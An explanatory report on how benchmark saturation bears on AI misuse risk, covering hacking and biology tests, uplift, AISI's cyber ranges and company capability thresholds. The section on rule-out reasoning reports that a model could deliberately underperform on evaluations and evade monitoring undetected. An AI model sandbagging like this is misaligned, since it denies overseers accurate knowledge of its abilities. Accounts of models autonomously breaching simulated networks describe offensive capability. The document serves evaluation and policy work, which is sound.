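# Benchmark saturation as a sign of growing misuse potential, and how capability thresholds are turned into harm estimates

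## What a saturated test can and cannot show

Companies that develop large AI models, and a few government institutes, test new models for skills that could help someone do serious harm, often in hacking or biology. The tests are meant to give some idea of how much a model could help with misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. The leading models now score at or near the top on many of these tests, and researchers disagree about what that means. A top score shows how well a model solved a set of puzzles, but governments and companies want to know about attacks and losses.

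### How the tests work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare what AI models can do. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), one of the best-known hacking benchmarks, uses 40 tasks from four professional-level hacking competitions. A model's score is the share of tasks for which it submits the right answer.

The tasks are capture-the-flag puzzles, self-contained hacking problems in which the solver must find a hidden string, the "flag". In one, the solver receives the files of a small website that asks for one-time passwords and must find its weaknesses and return the flag. Zhang and colleagues recorded how long the fastest human team took on each task in the original competition, with times ranging from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They tested eight models from 2024, and without hints none solved a task that had taken the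 fastest team more than 11 minutes.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which a model can attempt a whole attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built one called The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, that would take a person about 20 hours. Ranges are closer to real intrusions than puzzles are, because the attacker has to chain many steps across many machines. AISI's ranges are still easier than many real targets, because they have no active defenders and do not penalize a model for setting off an alarm.

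Benchmarks and ranges measure what a model does by itself. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the scale of attack, that comes from having the AI system rather than other tools. Suppose 100 novices try a laboratory task with only a search engine and 20 succeed, while another 100 try it with a search engine and an AI model and 30 succeed. The uplift is ten percentage points. The same model might answer every written question about the task correctly and still give no uplift if the novices lack the manual skill to do it.

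Two reports of "uplift" may describe different things, because organisations use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK institute uses it with bad actors and harmful tasks in mind, and OpenAI has applied it to differences between one model version and the next.

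### The arithmetic of a full score

A test is saturated when leading models score so close to its maximum that their scores no longer separate them or show how capable they are.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on a single scale with this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply the score rises with ability. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. The curve is S-shaped, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. On the scale that Ho and colleagues fitted to real results, OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, so one unit is roughly the distance between those two models.

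Suppose a test has 40 tasks and α is 4, a round number chosen for illustration. Model A's ability is one unit above the test's difficulty, and Model B's is two units above. Model A should score σ(4), or 98.2%, which is 39.3 tasks. Model B should score σ(8), or 99.97%, which rounds to 40.0 tasks. The one-unit gap between them is roughly the whole advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but their expected scores differ by only 0.7 tasks.

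If the same gap in ability falls in the middle of the curve, where one model is half a unit below the test's difficulty and the other is half a unit above it, the expected scores are 4.8 and 35.2, a difference of about 30 tasks.

Even the difference of seven tenths of a task may not show up in a single run. If the tasks are equally hard and independent of one another, Model A gets all 40 right in 48% of runs, and Model B in 99%.

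An evaluator has to reason in the other direction, from the score back to the ability. The same assumptions give these 95% ranges:

| Tasks solved out of 40 | True success rates that fit the result | Ability relative to the test's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34% to 66% | −0.17 to +0.17 |
| 39 | 87% to 99.9% | +0.47 to +1.84 |
| 40 | 91% to 100% | +0.58 upwards, without limit |

The bottom row contains the lower-bound argument. A perfect score is good evidence that the model's ability lies at least some way above the difficulty of the test. It is no evidence at all about how far above, because every higher ability fits a perfect score at least as well. **A saturated test gives a lower bound on ability and no upper bound.**

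In the row for 39, the upper limit of 1.84 depends entirely on one failed task, and that task may be faulty. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, cites a review of nine widely used benchmarks in which between 2% and 42% of the questions were invalid. Even at 2%, a 40-task test would contain about one invalid task, and if that is the one the model fails, the upper limit is meaningless.

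The difference between Model A and Model B is too small for a test of short puzzles to detect, but it may matter a good deal in long operations. Model A fails 1.8% of tasks and Model B fails 0.03%. In an attack of 32 steps, each as hard as one of the tasks and with no second tries, Model A would reach the end 56% of the time and Model B 99% of the time. These figures are not forecasts, because real attackers can try again and real steps differ in difficulty.

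The same thing happens with real measurements. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in hours of a human expert's time) that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly saturated METR's set of software tasks, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval gives a useful lower bound but barely limits how high the time horizon could be. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* later carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described capabilities as getting harder to measure.

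The lower bound holds only if the model solved the tasks by skill, and a model that saw the answers during training may have recalled them instead. The bound also applies only to ability at similar tasks. Ho and colleagues concede that no single number captures what a model can do, and in their data Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that uses images. AISI kept within these limits in the spring of 2026. It concluded from a model's success on a range that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, and it declined to say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

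Another reason to read scores as lower bounds, even on tests that are far from saturated, is that models do better when evaluators let them work for longer. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two cyber ranges and found that performance kept rising with the computing power used per attempt, with no observed plateau. A model that fails a task with little computing power may solve it with more, so a low score puts an upper limit on ability only for the amount tested.

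### How fast tests saturate

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 text-based benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated when chance alone could explain the differences between the top models' scores and those scores are close to the best that seems attainable. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has "stagnated". The distinction matters for assessing misuse risk because a hacking test on which every leading model is stuck at 30% still offers some evidence about what the models cannot do, while one on which they all reach 98% offers almost none.

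Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models, divided by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its uncertainty, and they classify values of 0.7 or above as high. If the best model solves 39 of 40 tasks and the fifth best solves 36, the index is 0.73. With the same percentages on a test of 4,000 tasks, it would be 0.04, because the gap is less uncertain on a larger test.

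By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. Age and test size predicted saturation best. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 were private. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

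The "nearly half" figure is less certain than it looks. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, the index discounts test size, treating a 40-task test as if it had about six tasks. Counting all 40 tasks in the example above lowers the index from 0.73 to 0.14. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated with full test sizes, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five bands, although the ranking hardly changed. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so models may have stopped improving on some of the 29 benchmarks without beating them. Despite these limits, the ordering holds, with small, old tests saturating first, and Cybench is small, with 40 tasks.

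Stanford HAI reports that the leading models gained 30 percentage points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions designed to favour human experts. On Cybench, the best score rose from 15% in 2024 to 93% in early 2026, the steepest rise among the report's benchmarks for AI agents. Zhang and colleagues had intended Cybench to stay relevant "for years to come".

A harder test can restore an upper bound on the best models' abilities for a while, because it includes tasks they fail, but building one is slow and expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal essay by a METR researcher, considers adding 50 tasks that would each take a skilled person 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task to establish its difficulty would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. It would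 also take long enough that models might saturate the new tasks before the test was finished.

### From ability to harm

Even if the harder test measured the model's ability exactly, three other quantities would remain unknown. People often confuse these quantities with one another when they argue about saturation.

Capability is what the model can do, and a benchmark samples part of it. Uplift depends on both the model's capability and the attacker. A professional who already has the skill gains little, while a beginner may gain a lot or may not know what to ask. The probability of a successful attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out, how often they try, and whether the developer's safeguards or the target's defences stop them. Expected harm depends on that probability and on the damage each successful attack does.

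Benchmark scores, uplift and expected harm can change independently. A model's score can double without any change in uplift if free software already did the same job. Uplift can rise while expected harm falls if defenders use the same models to repair their systems faster than attackers can break into them. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capabilities as "only indicators of risk, not measures of risk". *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) makes a similar point, that a capability is neutral in itself and becomes dangerous through a person's intentions and actions.

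When Murray and colleagues showed Cybench problems to a small group of cybersecurity experts, the experts disagreed about how good an indicator of misuse potential a saturated benchmark is.

Some people see saturation as a warning. They argue that many would-be attackers have limited skills, so a model that solves the hardest available puzzles probably gives them real help. They also argue that nobody can tell any longer where the model's abilities stop.

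Others, including Murray and colleagues, hold that a benchmark score is of little use for judging danger until a risk model connects it to harm. Such a model estimates the number of attempted attacks, the probability of completing each step, and the damage from each successful attack, and then how much the AI system changes each number.

Sceptics argue that the scores are poor proxies for misuse potential, because a puzzle isolates one technical problem while a real operation involves many connected ones. In their view, a benchmark score can rise from 15% to 93% while an attacker's chances of success barely change.

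## The view that a beaten test is a warning

People who read a beaten test as a warning reason from what the test contains to what attackers can do. Their argument has four premises:

1. The tasks in hacking and biology tests are parts of real attacks.
2. A model that solves those tasks reliably can replace skilled people, who are scarce.
3. Lack of skill is what stops many would-be attackers.
4. Models soon beat harder tests as well, so their improvement is not peculiar to one test.

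If all four are true, each beaten test means that more people can carry out attacks that used to require an expert.

Few people dispute that the tasks resemble parts of attacks. An intruder has to find a weakness in a program and then write code that exploits it, and hacking puzzles require both. Most tests leave out other parts of a real attack, such as staying unnoticed for weeks or collecting a ransom. The argument can still hold despite those gaps if the tests cover the hard parts, where an attacker would otherwise have to become an expert or hire one.

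Reliability matters because a novice often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. An expert can ask a model for five answers and pick the right one. In hacking, a novice can do nearly the same by trying all five, since an attempt often works or fails within minutes. In biology, a novice may discover a mistake only after weeks of laboratory work, so a model has to be more reliable before it can replace an expert.

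The shortage of skill can mean two things. Beginners may have lacked the ability to attack anyone, and models may now give it to them. Or skilled attackers may be short of time, and a cheap model that works around the clock lets them go after many more targets. The second argument holds even if models turn out to be of little help to beginners.

The premise about harder tests matters because a model can beat a single test without general skill, by recalling leaked answers or because its developer trained it on very similar puzzles. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model beats any one test for a reason like that. If the reasons were independent across tests, the chance of it beating three in a row that way would be under 3%. They are not fully independent, because a model trained heavily on puzzles will do better on every puzzle test. A new test is therefore most informative when it is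 a different kind of test from the old one.

The premise that models have beaten the tests is the easiest to check, because the dates and scores are public. Researchers can check whether a model replaces skill by giving it to novices in controlled trials. If lack of skill was holding attackers back, attacks should also increase some time after capable models become widely available, though better defences could hide the increase. It is harder to check whether test tasks are parts of real attacks, because someone has to break real attacks into steps and compare those steps with the tasks. Researchers can partly check this by testing whether models that do well on isolated tasks also complete whole simulated attacks.

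### Puzzles, simulated networks and task length

AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. It sorts its capture-the-flag puzzles into four levels of difficulty. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, apprentice-level tasks require less than a year of human experience and expert-level tasks typically require more than ten years. Success on the apprentice tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% on average by the time of the report.

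No model could complete any expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to a small group of companies because of its hacking capabilities.

Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model that led on the puzzles also led on this longer attack, which is some evidence that skill at puzzles carries over. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office-computer part of that network, so the failure is poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

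AISI then received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank models of similar ability. If two equally good models had nine successes between them, their scores would differ by three or more over a third of the time. But the results show that at least two companies had models that could finish The Last Ones, which no model had done before April.

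AISI also estimates time horizons for hacking, but at an 80% success rate instead of the 50% METR uses. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. The revision raised the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

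Some of the fall from 8 months to 4.7 may come from the choice of period. The *Trends Report* bases its eight-month figure on task lengths from early 2023 to mid-2025, whereas the later estimate starts in late 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. The later estimate is fairly stable. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and AISI's calculation from METR's software tasks gives 4.2 months.

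The estimates for the newest models are much less reliable. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), compared with the 100 million it allows on its ranges. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and solved the sixth once AISI removed the cap. AISI can calculate a time horizon for these models only by keeping the cap, because without it their success rates are too high.

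### Whether Mythos Preview was overhyped

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a leap in finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many tests and that no catastrophe had followed its release. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and reached different verdicts on finding weaknesses and on exploiting them.

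Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index of how well models exploit known weaknesses, then fitted a straight line to the best scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap and the size of each lead is uncertain, but both models were ahead of the trend.

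Epoch AI gives two reasons why the models had looked equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the benchmarks in the first comparisons, including Cybench, were also close to saturation. The gap became visible when researchers released harder tests. Here saturation led people to underestimate a model, as those who treat it as a warning would expect.

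No unsaturated benchmark was available for finding weaknesses, so Epoch AI had to use indirect evidence. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious software flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The increase coincides with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with a programme in which Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use to companies that wanted to search their own software. More searching finds more flaws even without any improvement in the ability to find them.

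A few cases suggest a smaller advance. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had already scanned it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE said that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. However, recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, and curl may have had few flaws left to find.

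A test by the security company XBOW is more direct evidence, because it compared models on the same tasks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6. But XBOW also considered the expected price, which matters to attackers too, and found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. That fits Epoch AI's conclusion that there was a large advance in exploiting flaws but that it was unclear how much models had improved at finding them on a fixed budget. Epoch AI still rejected the charge of mere hype, and expected that wide access to such a model would force defenders to repair flaws much faster.

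Models soon beat the harder tests too. ExploitBench, one of the new benchmarks that had revealed the gap, consists of 41 real flaws in the part of a web browser that runs programs from websites. Later in 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it.

Results from a rebuilt version of ExploitBench are evidence against the idea that such a score reflects a general skill. The model scored only 39% when the test used flaws from the previous three months, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release by the technology company noze. The model may have been trained on the older flaws or on published explanations of them. The newer flaws may also be harder, since people tend to find the easy ones first. Either way, the original score of 100% was a poor guide to how the model would do with an unfamiliar flaw.

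The same commentary reports that the model scored 42.4% on another benchmark, ExploitGym. ExploitGym's makers told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of its flaws can be exploited in the required way. If the score is a share of all the tasks, the model had solved about two thirds of the tasks that could be solved.

Some people who build hacking systems agree that AI is beating the tests but do not see this as a warning. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026) that the company's AI agents had passed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human experts. Slater called the benchmarks "useless" and thought testers were "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. If a system can beat every public test after a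 few weeks of work, then beating several tests in a row is weaker evidence of general skill than it first appears.

### Zero Energy

The Last Ones was a weakly defended network in which AISI had planted an attack path. AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy and published the first results on 1 December 2026. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its Cyber and Autonomous Systems team says the aim was to find out whether models can discover and exploit an attack path in a network where none was planted.

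The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate zones for corporate, management and research systems, with single sign-on, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a special workstation for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. The US security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, helped review its design. Each model began on an attacker's computer with network access but no login details. AISI told it to take administrative control of the research zone and gave it no other guidance.

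AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of a technical fault. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest success took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

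Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack would be. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking requests. The network had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intrusion and respond. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the most recent updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that accumulates in most companies. It is hard to say whether that last difference made the task easier or harder, because clutter gives an attacker more to search but also more weak points.

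The most awkward caveat is that a misconfigured router in the range let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected internal systems without breaking into the outward-facing machines, which was the first stage AISI had intended. The fault was accidental and real networks have similar ones, so finding it was a legitimate part of the attack. But the results are not evidence that the models could have got in without it.

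GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the same range, so the easy start and the missing defenders were not enough for every capable model to complete it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 100% for its success rate. That leaves little doubt about its reliability on this range, but how it would perform on other networks is uncertain.

The testing company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol a set of short, isolated challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on both. Those scores alone suggest a modest difference between the models, but on Zero Energy one of them always succeeded and the other never did.

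This comparison partly supports the warning, because a gain of a few points near the top of an easy test accompanied a very large gain on a long attack, as the arithmetic of a full score predicts. It also partly undermines the warning, because GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly beaten the easy challenges but still could not get through a well-designed network. A high score on short tasks does not by itself show that a model can replace a skilled intruder.

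The skills did not all improve at the same rate. On evasion, which means avoiding detection, Irregular measured 52% for GPT-6 Astra and 51% for its predecessor. Zero Energy had nobody watching, so it did not test evasion, the skill that had improved most slowly. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

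AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares two of AISI's ranges and describes the results as "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026", when a model first finished The Last Ones. The results are the strongest evidence so far for the premise that models will beat harder tests too. Zero Energy was a different kind of test from The Last Ones because nobody had hidden a solution in it, and models beat it the first time AISI used it. The results give less support to the premise about scarce skill because, as Zorz notes, AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

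### The biology tests

Models beat written biology tests earlier than the hacking ranges, though "beat" usually means that they outscored human experts rather than reached the top score. AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry, on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry ones.

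In 2022 models scored about 40% below experts on the biology set. They passed the experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored about 60% above them, according to AISI. The scores themselves rose from roughly 23% to roughly 61%, so the set was not saturated in 2025, unlike the longest of AISI's hacking tasks a year later.

AISI also asked models to write laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and graded them from 1 to 10. A score below 5 meant that at least one essential part was missing. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI had some of them carried out in a laboratory to check the grades. The best models were up to 90% better than human experts at advising people on how to troubleshoot an experiment. They did worse at designing a piece of DNA from start to finish. They could find the components in online databases but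 struggled to put them together in the right order.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public benchmark released in March 2024, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking, which its makers chose as stand-ins for hazardous knowledge. GPT-4 already answered about 82% of the biology questions correctly, so the test had little room to show later progress. LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse released in July 2024, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on practical research skills, such as reading figures, searching databases and spotting mistakes in protocols. Human biologists outscored the models of that time on most of it.

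The Virology Capabilities Test of April 2025 comes closest to measuring scarce skill. Its 322 questions, some with images, cover practical problems in virology laboratories and are meant to test knowledge that is hard to find by searching the web. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44%, twice the experts' average, but still got more than half the questions wrong. Those errors matter a good deal to a beginner who cannot tell which answers are wrong.

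A study by AISI is more relevant to the argument about misuse. It asked non-experts to write a protocol for a virology procedure, some with AI models and some with the internet alone. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with AI, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are successes divided by failures, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, this ratio would imply that about 54% of the AI group did. The result is direct evidence that a model can replace some of an expert's knowledge, but it doesn't show that the same people could have carried out the procedure.

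AISI concluded that some of the barriers that limit risky research to trained specialists "are eroding". The evidence supports this for knowledge, but not for manual skill, which written tests don't measure.

### Who holds the view

The NCSC is the most prominent body to have treated a beaten test as a reason to act. It responded to AISI's Zero Energy results on the day they were published with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC's judgement that it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet basic government standards. The NCSC advised organisations to assume that any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was out of date.

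The NCSC did not treat the result as a measurement of harm. It warned against reading it as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", and it expected that defenders could probably detect such attacks. It argued for acting immediately partly because open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, trail the best closed ones by only four to six months, and it expects them to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so Zero Energy's results with safeguards off may better indicate what those users could do than what people could do with the public versions of OpenAI's models.

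The agency's reasoning relies more on the scale of attacks than on beginners becoming experts. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying in November 2026 that the danger was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Horne was concerned that attackers could now find and exploit far more long-tolerated weaknesses. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without changing what attackers want.

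On this view, cheap attempts matter a lot even when most of them fail. Suppose an attack on a real company costs $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes on Zero Energy, and works once in 20 attempts. A criminal with $10,000 could attack 59 companies and would have a 95% chance of breaking into at least one. The success rate is invented and the attempts would not be fully independent, but the example shows why a defender might worry about an unreliable model.

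The NCSC held a version of this view well before AI models beat the tests. In a 2024 assessment, it expected that AI tools for sale in criminal markets would "almost certainly" spread better capabilities to criminals and states from 2025 onwards. It assumed no major breakthrough in AI in the following two years. In a 2025 forecast, the agency considered it highly likely that AI would help skilled attackers discover and exploit unknown flaws by 2027. The test results strengthened a position the agency had already reached on other grounds, so its agreement with them is not wholly independent evidence.

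The same models might not help attackers and defenders equally. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A defender who lets a model change a live system risks breaking it, whereas an attacker has little to lose from a failed attempt.

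Other bodies reached similar conclusions from Mythos Preview alone. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called the model and the trend behind it a national security risk that needed urgent action. In *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, NCSC New Zealand expected malicious actors to exploit newly found flaws faster and on a larger scale. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned that AI could transform hacking and defence within months. By early November experts had not yet seen an increase in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws.

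## How AI companies act when tests no longer rule danger out

When a model passes a test for a dangerous ability, a government agency can issue a warning, but the company that built the model has to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. For several years the main companies relied on rule-out tests, in which evaluators treat a model's failure as evidence that it lacks the ability.

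### Rule-out reasoning

A company cannot safely test whether its model would help someone build a real weapon, so it tests something easier. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Anyone who could do the dangerous thing could also pass the easier test.
2. The model fails the easier test, even when testers try hard to get its best performance.
3. So the model cannot do the dangerous thing.
4. So the company can release it without special safeguards.

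In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR says companies implicitly rely on low scores in this way. In November 2024, Arthur Goemans, Marie Buhl and colleagues formally applied this reasoning to hacking in a template for a "safety case", a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. A developer who follows the template lists the ways a model could contribute to serious attacks, chooses proxy tasks for each, and argues from the model's failures on them that it cannot do serious harm. They called this an inability argument.

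Passing a test for a dangerous ability can be much weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model has the ability. A model with the ability would pass the test 95% of the time, and a model without it would pass 10% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to 1.4%. If it passes, the chance rises to 70%. Now suppose models have become so good at test-like tasks that even those without the ability pass 90% of the time. A pass then raises the estimate only from 20% to 21%, so the company can't rule the ability out but has almost no new evidence that the model has it.

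A test can also wrongly rule out danger before it saturates, if testers do not get the model's best performance. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in the public history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts. Its original policy had also required tests to give warning while models were still a sixfold scale-up away from the danger, but Anthropic dropped this requirement because it could not predict that safety margin with confidence. A newer worry is that a model might fail tests on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being caught.

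Researchers expected that tests would stop ruling out danger. In September 2024, two months after the release of LAB-Bench, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting faulty laboratory instructions, close to the experts' 79%. Around the start of 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research told the publication Transformer that inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, would "fail over the next year".

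When a model does too well on tests to rule out a danger, the company can treat the danger as real and add safeguards, or it can look for other evidence that the model falls short. Anthropic did some of both with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model had maxed out the tests for a threshold that concerned automated AI research, not misuse. Anthropic asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully do the job of an entry-level colleague, and they said no. Anthropic conceded that such assessments were "more subjective than we would like", and published a report on the model's sabotage risks to avoid relying on them alone.

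### What the thresholds say

Companies tie these decisions to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability set in advance at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, or of the probability of a given harm, that someone considers unacceptable. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared three companies' cyber thresholds in July 2026 and found both capability and risk wording. The table paraphrases those thresholds and the companies' biological ones.

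| Company and level | Cyber | Biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | None | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. A higher threshold covers replacing scarce, world-leading experts in developing new weapons of that kind |
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Helping novices to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
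| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Without human help, developing working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or creating a threat without human intervention |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Giving enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Giving attackers with low or medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on the same scale |

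OpenAI defines its thresholds by ability. Testers can look for an ability directly, but finding it does not show how much damage will follow. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds by added harm, which is closer to what the public cares about. No test measures added harm, so the company needs a risk model to apply these thresholds.

Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold describe roughly the same harm, but they point out that a model could meet the first and not the second. For example, a model that automates attacks meets OpenAI's definition regardless of who uses it, but it might add little harm if only a few vetted security teams have access.

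A model reaches Anthropic's biological thresholds by having a particular ability, but in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) Anthropic judges safeguards by whether users become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". The policy has no cyber threshold. An earlier version listed hacking as a possible serious risk for which the right threshold was unclear. Anthropic removed that entry in February 2026 without settling what the threshold should be.

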